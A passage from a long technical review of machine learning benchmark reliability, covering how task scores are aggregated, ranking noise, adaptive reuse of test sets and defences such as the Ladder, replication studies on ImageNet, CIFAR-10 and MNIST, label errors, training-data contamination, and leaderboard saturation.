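A plain average treats a point on one task as worth the same as a point on any other. Dehghani and colleagues doubt this because tasks differ in difficulty, in the score that guessing would earn, and in how much room there is to improve. Averaging across datasets was unpopular until recently because errors on different datasets may not be comparable.

The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Equal percentage improvements count equally, so going from 20 to 22 on one task raises the mean as much as going from 80 to 88. In the worked example it gives 74.2 for A, 73.6 for B and 72.9 for C, the same order as the plain average. It suits cases where relative gains matter, but a score of zero on any task makes the whole mean zero.

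Average rank uses only the order of the methods on each task, so it ignores the size of each lead. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) gives this as the main drawback of average rank. A and B each finish first twice and last twice, and C is always second, so all three have an average rank of 2. A variant called robust average rank first sorts accuracies into buckets one percentage point wide and gives every method in a bucket the same rank, so that trivial leads don't count. Another rule works like an election with run-offs. C would be eliminated first because it never wins a task, and A and B would then tie with two tasks each.

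Grouping means averaging related tasks first and then averaging the groups. This prevents a suite with many similar tasks from counting one ability several times, as can happen on VTAB, where two tasks use the same set of simulated images. Somebody must decide which tasks are related and accept that every group deserves equal weight. The choice of groups can change the winner. In the example, grouping tasks 2 and 3 gives the order A, C, B, while grouping tasks 1 and 4 gives B, C, A.

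The rule for combining task scores does not always matter much. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, which introduced VTAB, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) tried more complex rules on their 18 methods. The methods' relative performance did not change, so the researchers kept the plain average for simplicity. On that suite, the selection of tasks seems to matter more than the rule.

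### How much of the reshuffling is noise

The re-ranking counts don't account for how scores vary with the choice of test questions and with random choices in training. Two models of nearly equal quality will often swap places for those reasons alone. Dehghani and colleagues recommend significance tests for future benchmarks but did not apply any to their own re-rankings.

The correlations of 0.60 on VTAB and 0.65 on SuperGLUE are much higher than pure noise would have produced. If all 32 models on VTAB were equally good and independent noise of the same size decided every score, a single task's ranking would still agree slightly with the ranking by full average, because each task makes up one-nineteenth of that average. For normally distributed noise, the expected Kendall correlation is (2/π) × arcsin(1/√19), or about 0.15. For SuperGLUE's eight tasks it is about 0.23. The models must therefore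 have differed in general quality, and scores on different tasks largely reflected the same differences.

The cause of the remaining disagreement is harder to identify because the 2021 paper does not measure how often two halves of the same task rank the models differently. Splitting each task's questions in half and ranking the models on each half would give that rate. Only disagreement beyond it could come from real differences between tasks.

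Later work shows that the winner can change often even when the type of task stays the same, at least near the top of a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two models tied for first at 79.2%. The paper re-ranked all the models 5,000 times, each time on 268 tasks drawn at random from the 500, with repeats allowed. The two leaders came first with probabilities of 30.5% and 29.0%, and the third-place model with 26.4%. Thirteen models had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks, so the paper placed them in one unresolved leading group.

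The same procedure estimates how much luck inflates a winner's score. For each draw, the team compared the top model's score on the draw with its score on all 500 tasks. They then averaged the excess and scaled it down to the noise level of the full benchmark, which gave 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In 12 of the 14, the leading group held more than one model. Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing winners on one half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

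A suite can make this problem worse by averaging large and small tests together. Longjohn and colleagues give an example with two models and three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The true accuracies are all 50%, except that model B has 52.5% on the smallest task, where it gets 115 questions right and A gets 100. B's lead in the average is real, but the 95% interval for the difference (A minus B) runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, which includes zero. A plain average gives the 200 questions the same weight as the 20,000, so about 97% of its noise comes from the smallest task. They show that a statistical model with informative priors would correctly favor B, although the priors in their example already had B ahead of A.

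Testing all models on the same questions makes the differences between their scores less uncertain, because a hard question tends to lower every model's score. Longjohn and colleagues calculate that if two models' aggregate scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference between them is about 70% of its value for independent scores. This is one reason comparing two models' separate error bars is a poor way to test which is better. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends reporting the uncertainty of the rank itself, but it analyses only one benchmark at a time and leaves combining several, which the lottery claim requires, to future work.

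Randomness in the model is a separate source of noise. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One configuration of GPT-6 Astra, run five times on the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents, scored 90.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best score in the comparison was 91.6%, a lead of less than half that standard deviation. Zhai and colleagues reduced this noise on VTAB by running each final test with three random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices, and reporting the median.

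Some noise in evaluation does not change the ranking. On some benchmarks, another language model judges which of two answers is better, and its verdict on the same pair can change between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated such an evaluation ten times with ten candidate models. With the main judge, the top one, three and five contained the same models in every run, because each result pooled roughly 500 to 800 verdicts and the errors largely cancelled out. Two other models in the middle of the table swapped places in four of the ten runs.

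### Methods with different strengths

In VTAB, the ranking of methods changes with the type of task because the methods have different strengths. Zhai and colleagues compared networks trained on labelled photographs with networks trained without labels, for instance by predicting how far a picture had been rotated. The networks trained with labels did far better on ordinary photographs. The two kinds performed about equally well on specialised images, and the networks trained without labels were slightly better on structured tasks. This is probably because learning to name the object in a photograph teaches a network to ignore the object's position and angle, which it needs for many structured tasks.

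A reversal with a cause like this will happen again on similar tasks, but the overall winner also depends on the mix of tasks, which is where luck has an effect. VTAB has seven photographic tasks, four specialised and eight structured. A suite with two structured tasks would have widened the lead of training with labels, and nobody can say that one mix is correct without saying what the models are for. Zhai and colleagues defined the target as the best average over all tasks that a human can solve from visual input alone. But they picked the 19 tasks by hand, so there is no way to calculate a margin of error for their average as an estimate of the average over all such tasks.

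Changing the mix of tasks is more likely to change the ranking when the gaps between scores are small. With 1,000 labelled examples per task, a standard network trained on all of ImageNet's labels averaged 65.6% on VTAB, one trained on a tenth of the labels plus the rotation exercise averaged 64.8%, and one with no earlier training averaged 42.1%. A modest change in the mix could reverse the first two, but only a very unusual mix would put the third ahead of either.

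Recent comparisons also show that tasks with similar descriptions can rank models differently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked language models by how reliably they judge other models' answers, using three benchmarks designed for that purpose. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all of them. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collected published correlations between agent rankings. For one set of six varied benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In one competition, the correlation between the public and hidden tests was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for carrying out tasks. But the −0.13 comes from 13 entries and has a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45, so it is compatible with anything from a strong reversal to moderate agreement.

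### Choosing a few tasks that keep the order

If the choice of tasks were mostly a lottery, small samples from a large suite would give unrelated rankings. Several groups tested this in 2026, mainly because evaluation has become expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that running one model on one long computer-use benchmark costs about $4,000. Most of these studies report the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. It gives more weight to large changes in rank than Kendall's measure does, and it is usually higher when the rankings are similar.

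Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, used three tables of scores: 35 methods on 112 datasets for classifying time series (measurements recorded over time); 31 models on 57 language datasets; and nine recommender systems on 30 datasets. They described each dataset by features that do not depend on benchmark results, such as summary statistics of the data. One selection method, farthest-first, starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. In each of 200 trials, they hid a fifth of the datasets, chose between 2 and 20 from the rest, and compared the ranking on the chosen datasets with the ranking on all the datasets.

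The best strategy for choosing time series datasets reached a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with only five of them. Random choice also did well, averaging about 0.92 over all subset sizes for time series and 0.93 for language, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 for the best strategy. For recommender systems, random choice gave 0.83 and no strategy did better.

A subset of datasets can put 31 models in nearly the right order and still often get the top one wrong, which is the mistake that matters most for a claim to the state of the art. Gusev and Zaytsev also reported the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On the language datasets, the strategy with the best Spearman correlation averaged about 0.44, while random choice averaged 0.64.

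Aggarwal and colleagues looked for the smallest subset of tasks that kept the order of computer-use agents at a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95. They left out one agent at a time, chose the tasks using the other agents' results, and then checked the score of the agent they had left out. To avoid picking a subset size that passed by luck, they also required the correlation to hold with one task fewer and one task more. The smallest subset had 50 of 295 tasks for OSWorld and 26 of 143 for CUA-World. For OSWorld 2.0, which has longer and harder tasks, it had 52 of 63. That subset removes few tasks, and its agreement with the full benchmark is close to guaranteed because the two share most of their tasks. A plausible reason for the difference is that small suites of long tasks have less repetition to remove.

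*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports an even closer match. A subset of 40 tasks, five for each ability the benchmark covers, preserved the ranking of 24 entries with a Kendall correlation of 0.95, so about seven of the 276 pairs switched order. Almost any subset of 40 did nearly as well, as long as it had five tasks for each ability. That condition removes much of the lottery, because it fixes the mix of abilities and varies only the tasks that test them.

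Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, took a related approach, running a few benchmarks for each new model and predicting its other scores from the correlations among earlier models' scores. He tested this on 5,452 language models and the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. Predictions from one well-chosen subject explained 86% of the variation in the missing scores (R² = 0.86). Five well-chosen subjects explained 92%, and five random subjects explained 89%.

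Most of the variation in such a table is between good and bad models, and almost any subject will pick that up. An R² of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that the top two models are in the right order. R² was lower when the benchmarks were more varied. For 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, five well-chosen benchmarks gave an R² of 0.61 and five random ones gave 0.56. In a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks with two-thirds of the scores missing, no method beat choosing benchmarks at random. One method was expected to explain 76% of the variation by its own estimates, but it did worse than always predicting the average.

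Smola also tried selecting benchmarks with a whole group left out, such as all tasks of one type. The selected benchmarks then predicted results on the missing group no better than random ones did. So a small subset can stand in for the suite it came from, but there is no reason to expect it to stand in for tasks the suite never included. This limits what all the subset studies can show about the lottery, because they treat the ranking on the full suite as correct, whereas Dehghani and colleagues asked whether a different suite would have been just as legitimate.

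### Comparing models across many benchmarks

Another approach is to use every available benchmark. That brings back double counting, because a benchmark that appears in five slightly different forms counts five times. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) calls this multiplicity. It collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only about a tenth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, since developers choose which results to report.

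Their method first puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Each benchmark i gets a curve that gives the expected score of a model with ability θ:

fᵢ(θ) = Φ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

Here bᵢ is the benchmark's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. An easy benchmark can therefore still help rank weak models after strong ones have reached its ceiling. The next step is to compare the benchmarks' written descriptions and weight each benchmark by one divided by the crowding around it. A benchmark that resembles no other has a crowding of 1 and keeps its full weight. A benchmark and four exact copies of it each have a crowding of 5, so each gets a fifth of the full weight and the five together count as one benchmark.

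Lin and Lin tested this by adding four copies of each of eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time, and measuring how far the models moved in the ranking. With a simple average of standardised scores, the models moved by 5.9 places on average. With the curves but equal weights, they moved by 1.95 places, and with the crowding weights by 0.63, although in the worst case one model still moved by 44 places. The advantage disappeared when only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, because the original then had only a fifth of its usual weight even for models without those scores. Lin and Lin corrected this by calculating the crowding separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it had scores, and the average movement in that test fell to 0.15 places.

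Copies are an artificial test, and real benchmarks that look alike may measure different things. When Lin and Lin held back whole families of related benchmarks, crowding weights and equal weights predicted the rankings on them equally well. Adding more benchmarks did improve the predictions. Among models with at least three scores in a conventional suite of ten, the average Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.80 using that suite and 0.84 using the full pool. Some of this gain may come from mismatched test conditions, because removing the 38 benchmarks with conflicting settings made the gain in a broader sample smaller and no longer statistically significant.

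A correlation of 0.80 on benchmarks that played no part in the ranking is strong evidence that rankings are not mostly luck, at least for a broad population of models. But when Lin and Lin repeated the exercise on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, the correlation was only 0.17 with ten tasks and 0.25 with the full pool. That test covered 30 configurations from three older model families, all prompted without worked examples. The low correlations could come from noise, small differences between the configurations, or tasks that have little in common, and the study was not designed to separate these explanations.

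## Theory and replication studies on repeated use of one test set

Even when researchers agree on a benchmark, its rankings can be wrong because they have used the same test set too many times. In adaptive reuse, a researcher tests a model, looks at the score, changes the model and tests again. Each change carries a little information about the test set into the next model, so the model is no longer independent of the test data, as a fair score requires. Statistical theory gives good reasons to expect serious damage from adaptive reuse, but researchers who built new test sets to check found surprisingly little.

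### What the theory predicts

Take a test set of n questions and k models, all finished before anyone looks at a test score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result for this case. The probability that at least one model's test error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The exponential part limits the chance of a misleading score for one model, and multiplying by k extends that limit to the chance that any of the k models has one. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, the bound falls to 5% when ε is 0.023, so with 95% confidence all 1,000 scores are within about 2.3 percentage points of the truth. The margin would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million. Comparing many models on one test set therefore adds little error, as long as nobody uses the results to design the next model.

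Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that data are no longer fresh once earlier results from them influence the choice of analysis method. Formulas that assume fresh data then no longer apply, even if the method itself is otherwise reliable. The paper's everyday examples include tuning a model's settings on held-back data and the repeated submissions to the ImageNet contest.

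Blum and Hardt show how much repeated submissions can inflate a test score, using an attack that needs no machine learning. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions with secret answers. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses and notes the scores. About half of the lists score above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on this test set, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list scores well above 50% on the test set but would still score about 50% on new questions.

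The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, that is 0.32, or 32 percentage points. The proof leaves out a constant factor, so 32 points is the scale of the worst case, not a forecast. For this attack, a rough calculation with the normal distribution gives about 7 points. The bigger problem is how fast the gain grows. Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles it, whereas quadrupling the number of models fixed in advance would only widen the margin of error from 2.3 points to 2.4.

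### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where entrants submit again and again. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limited how often entrants could resubmit and rounded the scores, but only to five decimal places. The Ladder releases much less information:

1. The organisers choose a step size, for example one percentage point.
2. An entrant submits a model, and the system measures its error on the test set.
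3. If the error is lower than the entrant's best published error by more than the step, the system publishes the new error, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise the system shows the old best error again, and the entrant learns only that the new model was not clearly better.

If the best published error is 20%, a model with 19.4% error leaves the displayed error at 20%, and one with 18.8% error changes it to 19%. The attack with random guesses fails because nearly all guesses get the same reply.

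The proof counts the possible histories of replies an entrant could receive. With a step of one point, the published error can fall about a hundred times at most, however many models the entrant submits. A short list of which submissions lowered the error, and to what value, therefore describes the whole history. Because there are few possible histories, the replies could have led the entrant to build only a few different models, and the formula for models fixed in advance can cover all of them at once. If the leaderboard published every exact score, the number of possible histories would multiply with each submission, which is the source of the √k.

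With the best choice of step size, the Ladder's worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This is a weak guarantee at ordinary test set sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, the theorem limits the error to about 16 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the limit grows slowly with the number of submissions, reaching about 19 points for a million. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even when entrants fix all their models in advance.

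In their experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. They used a version that sets its own step size, counting an improvement only if it exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two models. When they ran the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 secret labels, the ordinary Kaggle score became badly biased as submissions increased, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder and Kaggle's system gave nearly the same ranking, and the few small changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had happened in that contest, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition.

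An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit on information. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the Ladder and cut the worst-case error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test examples. Ignoring constants, the error for 10,000 examples falls from 0.046 to 0.025.

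Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's performance on the training data and the test set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close, a single bit of information. If they differ, the analyst gets the test-set figure with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, provided that the analyst overfits no more than about n² times.

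### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers used the test images of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, for about a decade without such protections. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the effect of this reuse by building new test sets in the same way as the originals. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that its makers had used, and two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions. They then tested models from ten years of research on both the old and the new images.

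Every model did worse on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When an ImageNet answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the 2013 contest winner.

| Benchmark | Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
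|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

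Recht and colleagues split each drop in accuracy into three possible parts: random error in the new test set, overfitting to the old one, and a difference between the two sets of images. Random error is too small to explain the drops, because 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. Overfitting should have hurt newer models most, since their designers had seen more results on the old images, but newer models lost the least. Each point that a model gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. The drops therefore probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder.

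In a further experiment, Recht and colleagues recorded how often workers agreed that a photograph showed its labelled object, then assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. On the set that best matched the original's rate of agreement, models scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the original. On a set with a higher rate, the drop was 3.2 points, and on the photographs with the highest agreement, scores rose 2.1 points above the original. A small choice in how to clean the data therefore moved scores by about 14 points, a larger change than a decade of tuning could plausibly have produced.

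They also offer a simple model of why the order survives a change in difficulty. Give every image a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and give each network a skill s. The network's expected accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. Whatever the values of μ and σ, more skill means higher accuracy, so two test sets that differ only in difficulty rank every network the same way. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation. They also leave one loophole open. If reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the results would look just as they do.

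Closing that loophole requires test data from exactly the same source as the original, and researchers came close to this with the digit dataset MNIST. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them by working out the original image processing and adjusting it until the reconstructed training digits matched the published ones almost pixel for pixel. All the models made somewhat more errors on the recovered digits. The error rate rose from 0.82% to 1.08% for LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, from 0.41% to 0.51% for the more modern ResNet-18, and from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best model. Each increase is close to the margin of error for a single model, but the change was in the same direction for all of them. The models' ranking barely changed, and the best model stayed the best.

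Even in this comparison, some of the gap may reflect who wrote the digits, because almost half of the published test digits came from just 48 writers, all US Census Bureau employees. Yadav and Bottou doubt that these writers mattered much, because the writers' neat digits cause few of the errors.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to researchers comparing models on the same digits, so that a comparison depends only on the digits that one model reads correctly and the other doesn't. Suppose that, out of 10,000 digits, model A misreads 200 and model B misreads 170, including 40 that only A misreads and 10 that only B misreads. After 50 experiments on the test set, the margin around A's 2% error rate has widened to half a point either way, too wide to tell it apart from B's 1.7%. But the split of 40 to 10 is uneven enough that researchers could still conclude with 95% confidence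 that B is better, even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. The calculation assumes that researchers fix the comparisons in advance, so it makes long-lasting rankings plausible but doesn't prove that they survive adaptive reuse.

### Overfitting in Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's competitions provide a cleaner and larger test. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout the contest, and a private part, whose scores are hidden until the end and decide the winner. If entrants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

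*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and the largest with more than 35,000. In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap was usually under two percentage points and was positive about as often as negative. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had an obvious defect. One did not split its public and private data randomly, three had a public or private test set of only 90 to 209 examples, and one drew its roughly 4,000 examples from the brain recordings of just seven people.

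The best submissions showed slightly more sign of overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public data than on the private data. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce in most of the biggest contests, particularly among the top submissions, which had adapted most to the public data. But with around 200,000 test examples, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Most likely, adaptive overfitting exists but usually inflates scores by less than a point.

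That is small compared with the 7 to 32 points of the theory, but many new records, as on SWE-bench Verified, are also gains of less than a point. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because noise alone reorders a crowded leaderboard. Their results are better evidence for the scores of Kaggle's leading entrants than for their exact order. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a rough minimum for protection against overfitting.

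Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed the replication literature in *Are We Learning Yet?* and also reported little or no overfitting on SQuAD and the Netflix contest. Most of this work concerns classification, and they warn that overfitting may be worse on benchmarks where models predict a quantity.

### Why the damage was small

Several explanations fit the evidence, and more than one may be true. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers unintentionally follow something like the Ladder. A researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best gets very little information from the test set.

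Recht and colleagues add that researchers train networks by similar methods on the same training set and discard any that fit it badly, so the number of substantially different candidates may be small. The attack with random guesses works by choosing among unrelated lists of guesses, which ordinary research never produces.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* shows that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proves that such similarity reduces overfitting. If two equally good models disagree on 100 of 10,000 questions, and each is right on about half of those, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by only about 0.1 points. For two unrelated models with 90% accuracy, the figure is about 0.4 points. Choosing the best of a thousand similar models therefore inflates the top score much less than choosing the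 best of a thousand unrelated ones. Recht and colleagues likewise found that networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, but they saw little basis for preferring one explanation to another.

### Errors in the answer key

A test set can also contain wrong labels from the start. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. They used a model's predictions to flag examples with doubtful labels, such as a picture labelled "cat" that the model confidently classified as a dog. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

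About half of the labels the model flagged were wrong. The average error rate over the ten datasets was at least 3.3%, and the true rate must be higher because nobody checked the unflagged examples. The measured rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set, 1,428 had one clear correct label. For the rest, the workers saw both candidate objects, saw neither, or could not agree.

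Correcting or removing the bad labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger networks scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels and lower against the corrected ones, probably because the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes and larger networks learn them more thoroughly. When Northcutt and colleagues raised the proportion of mislabelled images in the ImageNet test set, an increase of 6% was enough for ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the correct labels. A company whose own data contains more label errors could therefore pick the wrong model.

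Careful labelling may not be the best use of money when the goal is only to rank models. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of a research group's work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, an organiser with unreliable annotators does best to buy one label per example and label more examples. This result does not cover systematic mistakes that models pick up in training, the kind Northcutt and colleagues found.

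### Contamination of language model benchmarks

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who co-designed the Ladder, concludes from the image studies that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not. His strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence against a strong benchmark lottery in image recognition, at least for the choice between network designs. Dehghani and colleagues found different winners on different tasks, but mostly in suites with a wider mix of tasks. Hardt's book on the subject, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, has a publication date of October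 2026.

Hardt doubts that the lesson extends to language models. In the image studies everyone trained on the same labelled photographs, but developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, and outsiders neither know nor control what that text contains. If it includes the test questions, or close copies, the benchmark is contaminated. The problem is older than language models. Liao and colleagues describe a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10, had duplicates in its training set, and that removing them lowered models' accuracy by up to 14% in relative terms.

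Contamination is a different failure from adaptive reuse, and the usual defences don't help. The Ladder limits what a developer can learn from scores, but a contaminated model was trained on the answers. Suppose model A would get 72% on new questions and model B 70%, but B has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. B then scores 73% and ranks above A. The explanations for mild overfitting assume that everyone uses the same training data, or at least that the training data are separate from the test, so they give no reason to trust this ranking.

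Hardt compares model B to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. He proposes training every model briefly on the same material for the task before testing it, which should shrink the advantage of models that happened to see similar questions earlier. This requires access to train the models, which companies do not always offer.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in public software projects and runs tests to check the fixes. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues add that the audit covered tasks that models often failed, and that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's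 software projects during training.

Of these two faults, exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them. They can also combine, because a model that remembers a project's actual repair may pass an over-strict test that a correct but different repair would fail. A developer near the top of the leaderboard could then gain a few points from its model's memory alone, and the ranking would not show this.

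### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Some leaderboards have no fixed questions to memorise. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that the site's policies still favoured a few large companies, which could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best result. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

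Luck inflates the best of many results on any leaderboard. If 27 variants were equally good, the top one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. Real variants differ in quality, which would account for some of the winner's lead, and new votes after release would gradually remove the rest. The inflation is therefore largest for models rated on few votes and for the company that tests the most variants.

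LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the study's accuracy and its charge of unfairness. It said that it invited all developers to submit more models, and that it did not treat others unfairly just because one company chose to run more tests. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public could not use them. Inviting all developers addresses the complaint about access, but it does not remove the statistical advantage of choosing among many variants. Publishing the number of variants behind each score would help readers judge how much of the score to attribute to luck.

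### Saturation, hidden tests and refreshed tests

Akhtar and colleagues' finding that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated depends on how they measured saturation. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, and divided it by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the standard error is calculated as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n.

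The number of questions assumed strongly affects the saturation index. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 89% on 10,000 questions. Treating the test as 100 questions gives an index of about 0.59, which is moderate saturation. Counting all 10,000 gives an index of almost zero, because a three-point gap on that many questions is far larger than chance would explain. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index both ways. The benchmarks ranked in much the same order (Spearman correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category. The figure of 29 therefore depends on a convention, while comparisons of saturation between benchmarks depend on it less.

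One of those statements is that benchmarks with larger test sets are less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, since more questions shrink the standard error. Another is that older benchmarks are more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those older than five years, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

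Akhtar and colleagues also compared public test sets with private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation. They conclude that secrecy alone does not protect a benchmark, because developers can train on similar material once they know what the questions are like. This is plausible, but they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy helps, because models can reach the ceiling of a private test by mastering the task, and their scores would still be more trustworthy than those on a contaminated public test. The Kaggle results are better evidence for hidden data, because entrants could not tune against the private scores during the contest, so those scores gave an independent check on the public ones. A private test of a commercial language model is harder to keep secret,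 because running it usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers.

The other main defence, which Akhtar and colleagues recommend, is to replace the questions regularly so that they have less time to leak into training data. Some organisers go further and have people write new questions that the current best model gets wrong, so the test gets harder as models improve. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved mathematically that progress on this kind of dynamic benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

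Refreshing a test also gives up the benefit that Yadav and Bottou identified, because models tested in different months no longer get the same questions. Organisers can recover it by rerunning older models on every new set, but this makes evaluation more expensive and works only while those models remain available.

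## Case histories of fields with and without a shared benchmark

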